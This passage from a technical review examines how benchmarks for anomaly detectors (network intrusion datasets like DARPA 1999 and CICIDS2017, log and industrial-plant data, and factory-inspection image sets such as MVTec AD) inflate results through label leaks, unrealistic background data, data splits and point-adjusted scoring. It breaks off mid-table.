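A large collection with good descriptions of its datasets could serve both purposes. Ding and colleagues split their real-anomaly datasets by number of features and found that deep detectors ranked an average of 2.6 places below simpler ones on datasets with fewer than 100 features, but only 1.7 places below on those with more. ADBench would be poorly suited to finding such a pattern because nearly half of its datasets, excluding image and text ones, have fewer than 20 features. Röchner and colleagues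 consider the descriptions in the new collection too coarse to define a scenario because they cover only general properties, such as size and language-model-generated subject tags. Klüttermann co-wrote both papers.

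## What went wrong with simulated attacks on networks and industrial systems?

Organisations rarely publish recordings of their network traffic, because the packets contain private e-mails and passwords. Security researchers therefore often build a test network, have programs imitate its users, and run attacks against it. Even if the attacks are realistic, the simulated users can spoil the benchmark. An anomaly detector learns what is normal from their traffic, and if that traffic is too regular, an attack stands out mainly because everything around it is so uniform.

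### The DARPA evaluations

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran two large comparisons of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The test network imitated an air force base. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes simulated traffic like that of a government site with hundreds of users on thousands of hosts. The test also included more than 200 instances of 58 types of attack.

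In 1999, eight organisations entered 18 systems. They received three weeks of development data, two of them free of attacks, and then two weeks of test data. The organisers ranked the systems by the share of attacks each detected with no more than 100 false alarms, or ten a day. The top four found between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect.

The 1998 data were reused in KDD Cup 99, a machine-learning competition with 25 participants. Campos (2026) notes in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* that researchers still widely cite the competition's dataset and its successor, NSL-KDD, despite their synthetic traffic and redundant records. ADBench's *http* dataset, on which the k-nearest-neighbours detector scored 0.03, also comes from KDD Cup 99.

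In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh criticised the evaluations, mainly the 1998 one, using only the public record. His most important point concerns false alarms, which should come entirely from the background traffic. He found no evidence that the organisers had checked whether detectors raise false alarms as often on the simulated traffic as on real traffic. He also found no sign that they had included "crud", specialists' term for the odd but harmless packets that are common on real networks and can look like an attack.

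The traffic was also light. McHugh calculated average rates of 9 to 51 kilobits per second on four training days, compared with about 500 kilobits per second for one university building with about 100 workstations. Nearly all the attacks that needed a response from the target went to a few machines, so a participant could have cut false alarms by ignoring the rest of the network, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so.

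McHugh left open whether these flaws had affected the results, writing "Perhaps and perhaps not". He argued that it was up to the organisers to show that they hadn't, for example with a pilot study.

### A detector that reads one byte

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection*, tested this with a trivial baseline that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It examines only one byte of each packet that requests a connection to a machine inside the network. During training, it records which of the 256 possible values occur. Afterwards, it raises an alarm at any new value, unless another new value appeared in the previous minute.

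The test data contained traces of 177 attacks. The table shows how many the detector found, with the number of false alarms in brackets, on the simulated traffic alone and after Mahoney and Chan mixed in an equal duration of traffic from a university server.

| Byte examined | Simulated traffic | With real traffic added |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, 3rd byte | 79 (43) | 0 (0) |
| Sender's address, 4th byte | 71 (16) | 0 (0) |
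| Sender's address, 1st byte | 64 (41) | 4 (0) |
| Time to live | 24 (4) | 5 (43) |
| Window size, high byte | 15 (2) | 7 (112) |
| Packet size, low byte | 15 (2) | 0 (1) |

Using the third byte of the sender's address, the detector found 45% of the attacks, which would have made it competitive with the best systems of 1999. The simulated traffic came from only 29 outside addresses, so almost any new address belonged to an attacker. The real server received connections from 24,924 addresses, 45% of which appeared in only one session. Unfamiliar addresses are normal on a public web server and give little reason for an alarm.

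"Time to live" is a counter that limits how far a packet can travel, and each router on the way lowers it by one. In many attacks the counter was one lower than in the background traffic, even for packets with the same sender's address. Mahoney and Chan attribute this to the layout of the test network, where one machine generated the attacks and another the background. This is a label leak, because the difference depends on which computer produced a packet and not on what the packet does.

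The simulated traffic was also too uniform. It contained 9 different time-to-live values, compared with 177 in the real traffic, and 7 window sizes, compared with 523. Except in two of the attacks, every simulated e-mail session began with a standard greeting, while 3% of the real sessions did not. *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) found the same lack of damaged or unusual packets using a different tool.

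### Adding real traffic

Mahoney and Chan wanted to save the benchmark, which had been expensive to make. They kept the staged attacks and shifted the timestamps of real traffic so that it appeared to arrive during the simulation. They did not need to remove the simulated background. If a field takes r₁ different values in the simulation and r₂ in real traffic, it takes between max(r₁, r₂) and r₁ + r₂ in the mixture. With 29 simulated and 24,924 real addresses, the mixture has between 24,924 and 24,953, so the simulated addresses make almost no difference.

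They then tested five anomaly detectors, four of which they had developed. They also judged whether each detection was plausible, meaning that the feature that triggered the alarm had some connection with the attack.

| Detector | Attacks found, simulated | Of these, plausible | Attacks found, mixed | Of these, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
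| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| SPADE | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With a limit of 100 false alarms (200 for SPADE), NETAD lost two-thirds of its detections and ALAD three-quarters. But the five systems stayed in the same order, so the simulated data had exaggerated how well they worked without changing their ranking. The ranking held partly because PHAD's developers had already stopped using the time-to-live field, which they knew to be an artefact.

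LERAD's plausible detections also fell by half, so not every lost detection was spurious. Extra traffic brings more false alarms, so a detector with a fixed false-alarm limit has to raise its threshold, which can make it miss attacks. The real traffic also contained some attacks, which may have taught the detectors to accept similar ones. All the real traffic came from one server, and Mahoney and Chan acknowledge that their judgements of plausibility were somewhat subjective.

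### CICIDS2017 and its corrections

In 2017, the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity staged a newer set of attacks over five days. A year later it ran a similar exercise on hundreds of virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. Both datasets, CICIDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018, describe the traffic as flows, each summarising one connection in about 80 features, such as packet sizes and timing.

The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists the faults that users reported, including duplicated packets, impossible timestamps, badly assembled flows and wrong labels, which are also a problem in the time-series archives. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen investigated the 2017 data in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021). Liu, Engelen and colleagues covered both the 2017 and 2018 data in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022) and produced corrected versions by rebuilding the flows from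 the raw traffic.

Most published results on these datasets come from classifiers trained on labelled attacks, and many are close to perfect. Campos easily reproduced such results with a random forest, which reached an F1 of 0.997 when trained on a random 70% of the CICIDS2017 flows and tested on the rest. But one attack can generate thousands of similar flows, and a random split puts some in the training set and some in the test set, so the classifier only has to recognise more flows from attacks it trained on.

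Campos therefore withheld whole attacks, or whole days where the data did not identify individual attacks. The best F1 fell to 0.519 for the random forest and 0.596 for XGBoost, which missed more than half of the attack flows. Besides changing the split, Campos limited the depth of the trees and trained on a smaller share of the normal traffic. Some of the withheld attacks also used a tool that did not appear in the training data, which makes the test harder than recognising a repeat.

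On the corrected data, with attacks still withheld, the random forest reached 0.905 and XGBoost 0.949. Withheld attacks were easier to detect after the corrections, which suggests that the errors had been lowering scores on these attacks while random splits kept the published scores high. Campos instead takes the results as a sign that flawed data lay behind many of the optimistic results in earlier work. It is unclear how much the corrections themselves helped, because Campos also dropped the attacks that had failed, and these may be harder to detect.

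Random splits still give almost perfect results on the corrected data. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), four classifiers detected at least 99.9% of the flows from known kinds of attack and raised false alarms on about 1% of normal flows. The paper treats these figures as an upper bound because flows from the same attack could again appear in both the training and test sets.

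Withholding part of a dataset doesn't test a detector on new attacks if every part contains the same ones. UNSW-NB15, the laboratory dataset with attacks from a traffic generator, has four parts, each with all nine categories of attack. When Campos withheld one part at a time, a random forest still averaged 99.3% accuracy across attack and normal flows, but only 38.2% when naming the category.

CIC-IDS2018 may also have a label leak. A classifier using flow data was surprisingly good at detecting a web attack that security tools normally recognise from the text of a request, which flow data does not include. Campos suspects that the way the attack was staged left a pattern in the timing or length of the connections, but did not test this.

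### Training on one network, testing on another

The 2017 and 2018 datasets contain similar attacks, mostly run with the same tools on different networks. Campos trained classifiers on each dataset and tested them on the other. The table compares the resulting F1 scores with the best results from withholding attacks within one dataset. The last column gives the F1 of a rule that flags every flow, calculated from Campos's flow counts.

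| Test data | Training data | Random forest | XGBoost | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Other attacks from 2017 | 0.519 | 0.596 | 0.33 |
| 2017 | 2018 dataset | 0.459 | 0.274 | 0.33 |
| 2018 | Other attacks from 2018 | 0.767 | 0.580 | 0.73 |
| 2018 | 2017 dataset | 0.776 | 0.381 | 0.73 |

The change of network hurt XGBoost badly but made little difference to the random forest. However, the random forest's scores on the 2018 data are less impressive when compared with the last column. Campos had reduced the normal traffic from about 13.5 million flows to 2 million, which left attacks as 58% of the total. At that prevalence, a detector that flags every flow scores 0.73. The random forest trained on the 2017 data had a precision of 0.90 on this test set. With all the normal traffic restored and the same false-alarm rate of 11%, its precision would be about 0.56.

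Studies of other networks also report drops in performance. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest reached 95% accuracy on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% on TON IoT, a dataset from connected devices, but its accuracy dropped sharply when it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of three datasets from industrial devices, in which the average F1 across classes fell by up to 30 percentage points.

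*Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a random forest with an F1 of about 0.97 on UNSW-NB15 was run on 538 events of new laboratory traffic and detected only one of the 105 attacks. Suricata, a conventional program that matches traffic against known attack patterns, detected 61 but raised 97 false alarms. The paper lists time-to-live values, packet sizes, connection rates and the mix of protocols among the possible causes of the random forest's poor result. The random forest raised no false alarms, so a lower threshold might have caught some of the attacks it missed.

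Training data can affect a detector's performance even when the learning method stays the same. *An Evaluation Framework for Network IDS/IPS Datasets* (2025) trained one detector on NSL-KDD and another on a newer version of UNSW-NB15, then ran both on live traffic in a test network. Across six kinds of network scanning, the detector trained on the newer data had consistently higher recall and F1, though the NSL-KDD detector had higher precision.

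### Log files and industrial plants

Log-file detectors look for unusual sequences of events in the messages that software writes as it runs. The usual benchmark is HDFS, which records file operations on a computing cluster. Le and Zhang (2022) note in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* that most deep models have a reported F1 above 0.9 on it. They tested five such models on four log datasets and found that the results depended heavily on how researchers chose the training data and grouped the messages.

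In *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets Used for Evaluation of Sequence-based Anomaly Detection Techniques*, Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2023) found that most anomalies in the six datasets they analysed had little to do with the order of events. Simple techniques, such as flagging any type of message that never occurred in training, could reach high detection rates. A high score on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a deep model has learned how events normally follow one another.

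SWaT, a standard industrial dataset, comes from a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore, where researchers staged about three dozen attacks over four days. One attack lasted almost ten hours and accounts for about two-thirds of the anomalous readings. A detector that found only this attack would have a recall of about 0.66 if recall is calculated per reading.

The Tennessee Eastman data comes from a simulated chemical plant. In the most common test runs, a fault begins after 8 of 48 simulated hours and continues to the end, so 83% of the readings are anomalous. An alarm that is always on has an F1 of 0.91. A rule that ignores the sensors and turns on the alarm after eight hours would get a perfect score if every test run contains a fault.

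In *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, a survey that covers both plants, Correia, Goos and colleagues (2024) conclude that each public dataset in their field has at least one fundamental flaw. They also object that the method for choosing the alarm threshold in most papers ignores real conditions.

### Laboratory attacks and real intrusions

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why network operators hardly used machine-learning anomaly detectors that did well in research papers. They pointed to the serious consequences of errors, the lack of training data and the great variability of normal traffic. Operators also can't tell from an alarm what the unusual activity means or whether it is malicious. Sound evaluation is difficult too, largely because suitable public data is scarce.

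*How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of this still applies. The researchers tested five recent anomaly detectors on customer data from two commercial security services covering about 5,000 Windows and 10,000 Linux users. The detectors use logs from individual computers instead of network traffic. They build a graph of which program started, opened or contacted what, and look for parts of it that differ from harmless activity. Researchers usually test these detectors on data from a later DARPA programme, in which one team attacked machines that another defended.

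In one experiment, Xiao and colleagues staged an attack on an isolated Windows machine and varied only the detectors' training data. The detectors' average ROC-AUC was 0.87 when they trained on harmless activity from that same, freshly installed machine, but 0.60 when they trained on activity from a real user's computer. Like the attacker, the user had downloaded files and connected to other machines, which made the attack less unusual. The two computers may have differed in other ways too, but the result closely resembles what Mahoney and Chan found when they added real traffic.

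Xiao and colleagues also tested the detectors on two real intrusions. One used hijacked Linux servers to mine cryptocurrency, and the other stole information from a Windows machine. The table gives ROC-AUC scores.

| Detector | Staged, Windows | Real, Windows | Staged, Linux | Real, Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthrus | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Kairos | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Flash | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
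| Nodlink | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Magic | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

A buyer relying on the staged Windows attack would have chosen Orthrus, which was little better than guessing on the real one, and overlooked Nodlink, which was excellent. On Linux, the staged attack was harder on average than the real one, and Nodlink led on both. Staged attacks are therefore not always easier, although four attacks are too few to establish a pattern. The real Windows case was unusual because the attacker was already inside when logging began, so the training data included the attack. Xiao and colleagues found their real attacks with a system of hand-written rules, so their sample excludes attacks that such rules miss.

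False alarms remain a serious obstacle. On the hijacked server, Nodlink flagged 86% of the malicious processes but also 18.5% of the harmless ones, producing nearly 40,000 false alarms in one day. These came from only 321 distinct programs, so grouping them by program would spare analysts much of the work. On another machine, whose activity kept changing, three of the five detectors flagged more than 23% of the harmless items in a week without any attack. To show how alarms might be explained, Xiao and colleagues give an example in which a language model decoded a disguised command and identified it as part of a mining attack.

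The information theft also shows why researchers still stage attacks. Nobody knows how or when that intruder got in, and the labels depend on the names of files and programs that investigators recognised as malicious. In a staged attack, the designers can log the start and end of each step. They can also safely repeat the attack after changing one thing, as Xiao and colleagues did with the training data. *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, by Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, describes a later Lincoln Laboratory test network designed to make such evaluations easier to run.

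Mahoney and Chan thought most of the DARPA attacks were realistic, since nearly all of them used published attack code, and that only the background traffic needed replacing. Their method works only for features that vary in the added traffic. All of their added traffic went to a single server, so they could not use it to check whether the simulation's destination addresses were realistic. Those addresses caused all of LERAD's remaining implausible detections.

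## Do results on benchmark images carry over to factory inspection?

Factories photograph their products to find scratches, cracks and missing parts. Like network operators, they have plenty of normal data, few confirmed anomalies and good reasons not to publish either. Researchers have therefore tested image detectors on everyday photographs, on deliberately damaged products and, more recently, on products from working production lines. High scores on one kind of image have often not carried over to the next, and new methods have lost their lead over older ones. This is only partly because the defects were artificial.

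### Everyday photographs

Many researchers test image detectors by treating one class of everyday photographs, such as horses, as normal and the other classes as anomalies. In *Explainable Deep Few-shot Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks*, Pang, Ding and colleagues (2021) warned that methods with a ROC-AUC above 0.90 on such tests could score only 0.60 to 0.70 on real defects, such as those in MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of damaged products. They took these figures from earlier studies, but their own results were similar. Deep SVDD, a hypersphere method, averaged 0.73 over the 15 categories of MVTec AD, scoring 0.94 on toothbrushes and 0.48 on screws.

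A picture of a ship differs from a picture of a horse almost everywhere, but a damaged screw may differ from a good one in a few dozen pixels. A detector can therefore tell ships from horses by their general appearance even if it misses small details. The drop also depended on the method. KDAD, which uses features a network learned from a large set of ordinary photographs, averaged 0.86 on MVTec AD in the same comparison.

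Pang and colleagues describe all nine of their datasets as having real anomalies. One of them, Optical, has 14,000 clean and 2,100 defective images. In *ISP-AD*, Krassnig and Gruber (2025) give the same counts for DAGM, a 2007 dataset they list as synthetic, so Optical is almost certainly DAGM.

### Products damaged on purpose

MVTec AD, which the machine-vision company MVTec introduced in 2019, has 5,354 images of five materials, such as carpet and leather, and ten objects, such as bottles and screws. Detectors train on 3,629 images of good items. The test set has another 467 images of good items and 1,258 images showing 73 types of defect. According to Krassnig and Gruber, people made the defects by hand and took most of the photographs under tightly controlled lighting. The images show little of the blur, dirt and uneven light found in a factory.

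In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) put the best ROC-AUC on MVTec AD above 0.999 as of 2024. An average category has about 31 good and 84 defective test images, or about 2,600 pairs of one good and one defective image, so a detector at 0.999 ranks only two or three pairs in the wrong order. In *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) report that leading methods often differ by less than one percentage point at marking the defective regions. They consider such gaps too small for a meaningful comparison, since results also vary randomly between training runs.

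Changing the background is enough to lower the scores. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a version of MVTec AD that shows the same products and defects against randomly chosen textures. Popular detectors lost 1.7 to 16 percentage points, and their ranking sometimes changed. As with the simulated network traffic, the weakness lay in the surroundings, not the anomalies. However, random backgrounds are artificial too, and many factory cameras face the same background all day.

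Heckler-Kram and colleagues built MVTec AD 2 as a harder successor to MVTec AD, with more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of item. The images include transparent and overlapping objects, normal items that vary a lot, and extremely small defects. The state-of-the-art methods they tested averaged below 0.60 on AU-PRO, a score between 0 and 1 for how fully a detector marks each defective region. MVTec keeps the labels for part of the test set secret and scores submissions on its own server.

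Methods have since improved on some of the items. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that mainstream methods scored below 30% on cans and rice. *SuperADD* (2026) reports a pixel-level F1 of 0.74 on rice and 0.88 on fabric, measured on the secret labels. Detecting defects on the cans remains an unsolved problem, and some of these defects are barely visible to the human eye. In the tests for *FLASH*, the SuperADD detector had a pixel-level F1 of almost zero on cans, even with an alarm threshold fitted to the real defects.

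### Images from production lines

Baitieva and colleagues, of the car-parts supplier Valeo and of Intel, presented their study at a workshop of CVPR 2025, a large computer-vision conference. They tested eight detectors on nine datasets, six of which they class as having real-world defects. These six include images of pills, metal parts, aircraft-engine blades and, in a dataset called VAD, a piezoelectric component with more than 20 types of defect. The defects in the other three datasets came from laboratories.

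The table gives the ROC-AUC of five of the detectors on two laboratory datasets and four real-world ones. PatchCore (2022) stores features of small patches from good images and scores a new patch by its distance from them. RD4AD (2022) trains one network to reproduce another's features on good images, then flags places where the reproduction fails. DRAEM (2021), SimpleNet (2023) and GLASS (2024) generate synthetic defects and learn to tell them from good images.

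| Detector | VisA (lab) | Real-IAD, 8 categories (lab) | BTAD (real) | Pills (real) | VIADUCT, 12 categories (real) | VAD (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.903 | 0.914 | 0.955 | 0.932 | 0.865 | 0.880 |
| RD4AD | 0.950 | 0.932 | 0.943 | 0.919 | 0.831 | 0.847 |
| DRAEM | 0.890 | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.861 | 0.798 | 0.577 |
| SimpleNet | 0.908 | 0.826 | 0.897 | 0.858 | 0.858 | 0.697 |
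| GLASS | 0.942 | 0.888 | 0.909 | 0.955 | 0.769 | 0.792 |

GLASS is one of the methods credited with more than 0.999 on MVTec AD, but it scored 0.79 on VAD and 0.77 on VIADUCT, behind both older detectors. Baitieva and colleagues conclude that the field has become biased toward MVTec AD, and that detectors relying on synthetic defects fail on more complex data such as VAD and VIADUCT. The second conclusion is too strong, because one such detector, SimpleNet, came second of eight on VIADUCT, and GLASS came first on the pills. On VAD, however, the three detectors that train on synthetic defects took the last three places. Some of VAD's defects are wires or solder in the wrong position, which a patch of random noise does not resemble.

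The results also don't show that real-world defects are harder in general. PatchCore averaged 0.92 on the five real-world datasets in the main comparison and 0.89 on the three laboratory ones. Every detector's two averages were within 3.5 percentage points of each other, and about half of the detectors did better on the real-world data. Baitieva and colleagues had deliberately picked harder categories from Real-IAD, which narrows the gap. Still, it is more likely that MVTec AD has become unusually easy for current methods than that laboratory defects are always easy.

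The training procedure also explains part of the drop. MVTec AD was not among the nine datasets, so the drop from 0.999 is between results obtained with different procedures. Many authors stop training when the test score peaks, or crop away the edges of the pictures, where false alarms can occur. Baitieva and colleagues did neither. In a separate experiment on VAD, they held back some labelled training images and used them to decide when to stop, which requires examples of real defects. SimpleNet's ROC-AUC rose from 0.684 to 0.825, and training took 12 passes through the data instead of 160.

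Image size changed the ranking too. When the researchers doubled image width and height from 256 to 512 pixels, PatchCore's average over three datasets rose from 0.916 to 0.941, while RD4AD's fell from 0.907 to 0.825.

To judge whether a ROC-AUC of 0.88 is good enough for a factory, Baitieva and colleagues also measured what share of good parts a detector could pass automatically while missing no more than 2% of the bad ones. On VAD, PatchCore passed 16.5% and the best detector, MMR, passed 27.6%. With MMR, people would still have to inspect nearly three-quarters of the good parts. On the metal parts, the best detector passed 82.8%.

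Artificial test conditions can also make a problem look worse than it is. Baitieva and colleagues edited test images to imitate blur, noise, shadows and small changes of camera position. PatchCore's average ROC-AUC fell from 0.916 to 0.744 and RD4AD's from 0.907 to 0.486. On the engine-blade dataset, which contains real changes of lighting, background and camera angle, PatchCore's score fell by only 0.016 and RD4AD's by 0.037. The products differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but someone who relied only on the edited images would expect RD4AD to fail when the lighting changed.

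Training images from a factory may contain defects that nobody noticed. Krassnig and Gruber photographed screen-printed decorative car parts on a factory floor and estimated that 2–5% of the supposedly fault-free training patches contained a defect. When Baitieva and colleagues replaced 4% of the training images with defective ones, PatchCore's average score over three datasets fell from 0.892 to 0.873 and SimpleNet's fell from 0.804 to 0.762.

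### How to make a synthetic defect

Krassnig and Gruber's dataset has 711 real defective patches and 245,664 synthetic ones. The synthetic set can be that large because a program can make a defect in a fraction of a second.

The simplest methods paste patches. CutPaste cuts a piece out of a picture of a good item, sometimes rotates or resizes it, and pastes it elsewhere. NSA also blends the edges to hide the seam.

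DRAEM starts from Perlin noise, a random pattern whose brightness varies smoothly, like clouds. Wherever the noise exceeds a threshold, the pixels become part of a mask, which produces irregular blobs. DRAEM fills the mask with a texture from an unrelated photograph and mixes it with the original. With an opacity of β, each pixel in the mask becomes

(1 − β) × original + β × texture

If the original brightness is 100, the texture's brightness is 200 and the opacity β is 0.3, the new brightness is 130. The result ranges from a faint stain at low opacity to an obvious patch at high opacity.

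Generative models learn what defects look like. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then turn pure noise into a new image step by step. AnomalyDiffusion uses such a model and some real defects to control where a defect appears and what it looks like. SimpleNet adds random noise to the features a network computes from an image of a defect-free item, rather than generating new images.

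A benchmark with real test defects measures how well a detector finds real defects, even if the detector was trained on synthetic ones. But if the same generator produced both the training and test defects, a high score may only mean that the detector has learned to recognise that generator's output.

A third use of synthetic defects is setting the alarm threshold. In *FLASH*, an image generator produces a few defects, and a program cuts them out and blends them into many pictures of good items. With thresholds chosen on these images, five detectors had an image-level F1 of 0.75 to 0.79 on the real defects in MVTec AD 2. Thresholds chosen on Perlin-noise defects gave 0.60 to 0.79. Fitting the threshold to the real test defects, which nobody could do in practice, gave 0.80 to 0.84. Thresholds for marking individual pixels carried over less well. For the SuperADD detector, F1 was 0.38 with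 the FLASH defects, 0.19 with Perlin noise and 0.52 with the real ones.

### Twelve ways to make training defects

Developers usually publish a detector together with its method of making defects, so it is hard to know which of the two is responsible for good results. *ASBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separated their effects by combining 12 synthesis methods with four detectors and testing the combinations on the labelled defects of five datasets: MVTec AD, BTAD, VisA, metal parts (MPDD) and magnetic tiles (MTD). It used the synthetic defects only for training.

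The table shows which synthesis method gave each detector its best image-level ROC-AUC. An asterisk marks the detector's own method.

| Detector | MVTec AD | BTAD | VisA | Metal parts | Magnetic tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DestSeg | DestSeg* | DRAEM | Fractal | AnomalyDiffusion | DestSeg* |
| DRAEM | DestSeg | CutPaste | DestSeg | NSA | AnomalyDiffusion |
| MemSeg | MemSeg* | NSA | Fractal | MemSeg* | MemSeg* |
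| AnomalyDiffusion | AnomalyDiffusion* | CutPaste | DestSeg | AnomalyDiffusion* | AnomalyDiffusion* |

Three of the four detectors did best with their own method on MVTec AD, and three did on the magnetic tiles, but none did on BTAD or VisA. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers have mostly validated these methods on MVTec AD. That would explain why the results on MVTec AD differ from those on BTAD and VisA, but not the results on the magnetic tiles.

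Results can differ greatly between datasets. With its best detector, CutPaste had the highest ROC-AUC of all 12 methods on BTAD, at 0.964, but scored only 0.856 on VisA, where DestSeg's method reached 0.951. These figures are somewhat inflated because the best of four detectors was chosen after the test. Some advantages did last. The methods from DestSeg and DRAEM, which use irregular and varied masks, had high averages across datasets and detectors, while simple patches did worse.

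Synthetic defects clearly helped these four detectors, which were designed to train on them. Without any, the detectors scored between 0.59 and 0.80 on MVTec AD, whereas the best combination reached 0.99. The share of synthetic defects in the training set mattered little. Raising it from 25% to 100% changed the average score for DRAEM's method on MVTec AD by less than 0.003.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether more realistic defects train better detectors. They compared six standard measures of image quality with ROC-AUC and report no correlation. This holds for FID, which measures how much two collections of images differ, but is doubtful for the Inception Score, which is higher for varied images with recognisable content. The Inception Score's correlation with ROC-AUC was 0.60 on MVTec AD, 0.69 on VisA and 0.53 on the metal parts. The paper gives a p-value of 0.88 for VisA, but all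 six p-values for VisA are copies of those for BTAD. With 12 methods, a correlation of 0.69 has a p-value of about 0.01. Among 30 correlations, one or two would look significant by chance, so this is only a hint that variety helps.

By FID, Krassnig and Gruber's synthetic defects were about as close to real ones (54 to 57) as two samples of real defects were to each other (54). If FID doesn't predict detection, this is little assurance that a detector trained on the synthetic defects will work. Krassnig and Gruber themselves say that the defects have to be judged by expert assessment and detection results. They found that adding even a few real defects to the training data improved detection of previously unseen defects.

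### Reusable containers

*Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers* (Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues, 2026) tests synthetic defects on reusable industrial containers. Its dataset has 3,085 images of four container types, and 1,156 of the images show real defects. Good containers are often worn and discoloured too, so a detector has to ignore a lot of harmless damage.

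The researchers used the synthetic defects in two ways. They trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on features from a pre-trained network, with the synthetic defects as labelled examples. They also used the defects in three existing detectors, DRAEM, DSR and SuperSimpleNet, which train on good images and make their own defects from Perlin noise. The researchers call these detectors unsupervised because they need no real defects.

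| Method | Defects in training | ROC-AUC on real defects |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | DRAEM's Perlin-noise defects | 0.65 |
| Classifier | Synthetic defects from the researchers' own recipe | 0.70 |
| Classifier | 5% of the real defects | 0.81 |
| Classifier | 10% of the real defects | 0.88 |
| Three unsupervised detectors | Their default Perlin noise | 0.87–0.90 |

On the materials in MVTec AD, the same classifier reached 0.995 with synthetic defects alone and 0.994 with 10% of the real ones. On the objects, it reached 0.87 and 0.89. Someone who tested it only on MVTec AD would have concluded that real defects were hardly worth collecting.

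Wahyudi and colleagues offer an explanation based on the network's features. They computed the average change in the features between good containers and really defective ones, d_real, and the average change that adding a synthetic defect causes, d_syn. The angle between the two is

θ = arccos( d_syn · d_real / (|d_syn| |d_real|) )

At 0°, real and synthetic defects change the features in the same direction, and at 90° the changes are unrelated. In an example with two features, real defects raise the first by 1 and do not change the second, while synthetic defects raise the first by 1 and the second by 3. The angle is then 72°. A classifier trained on the synthetic defects will rely mostly on the second feature, which real defects do not change.

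The measured angle was 42° for the MVTec AD materials, 65° for the objects and 73° for the containers. Even two halves of the real defects differ in direction, by 23° for the containers. Subtracting this natural variation leaves 27° for the materials, 28° for the objects and 50° for the containers. These differences match the results better than the raw angles do, because training on synthetic data barely lowered the classifier's score on the materials, and lowered it by 0.02 on the objects and 0.18 on the containers.

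That is still only three groups of images, and the containers come from a single application. Wahyudi and colleagues say the angle is "possibly" the reason, but they did not vary it while keeping everything else the same. An average can also hide differences between types of defect, since a crack and a stain may change the features in different ways.

The researchers think the unsupervised detectors did better than the classifier because their synthetic defects only have to differ from good images, not resemble real defects. But the detectors also learn differently from the classifier, so the gap between 0.65 and 0.87–0.90 can't be attributed solely to how the defects were used. Changing the kind of noise made no reliable difference to DRAEM or SuperSimpleNet. The researchers' own recipe matched the size of real defects and placed them mainly on the container, but it gave the detectors no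 advantage. SuperSimpleNet fell to 0.42 with this recipe because the masks were too small for it. None of the generators produced defects close to real ones, so it is unknown whether realistic defects would help.

DRAEM scored 0.88 on the containers with Perlin noise but 0.58 on VAD in tests by Baitieva and colleagues, so its good result may not carry over to other products. Training on real defects also helped little on VAD. Two detectors trained on 1,000 of them reached 0.89, while PatchCore reached 0.88 without any.

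## How do scoring rules and anomaly rates inflate results?

A detector's published score depends partly on how researchers count hits and on how common anomalies are in the test data. The length and number of anomalies are already set in recorded data, but researchers who inject anomalies choose both, and that choice can determine how well a useless detector scores.

### One hit counts for the whole stretch

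Point adjustment credits a detector with a whole anomalous stretch if it flags any point in it, but counts each false alarm as only one wrong point. If a detector flags one point by chance in a stretch of 100, all 100 count as correct, which is enough to outweigh dozens of false alarms.

Suppose a program ignores the data and flags each point at random with probability p. It misses a stretch of L points only if it flags none of them, which happens with probability (1 − p)^L. So it catches the stretch with probability 1 − (1 − p)^L.

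Under point adjustment, a program that flags any point in an anomaly gets credit for all of its points, so even random flagging can score well. In a series of 10,000 points with five anomalies of 100 points each, a program that flags each point at random with probability 0.02 catches each anomaly with probability 1 − 0.98^100 = 0.867. On average, it gets credit for 434 of the 500 anomalous points and flags 190 of the 9,500 normal ones. These expected counts give a precision of 434/624 = 0.70, a recall of 0.87 and an F1 of 0.77. Without adjustment, the program gets credit for only the 10 anomalous points it flags on average, and F1 is 0.03.

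The next table keeps the 500 anomalous points and the alarm rate but divides the points into anomalies of different lengths.

| Anomalies | Chance of catching each | F1 before adjustment | F1 after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
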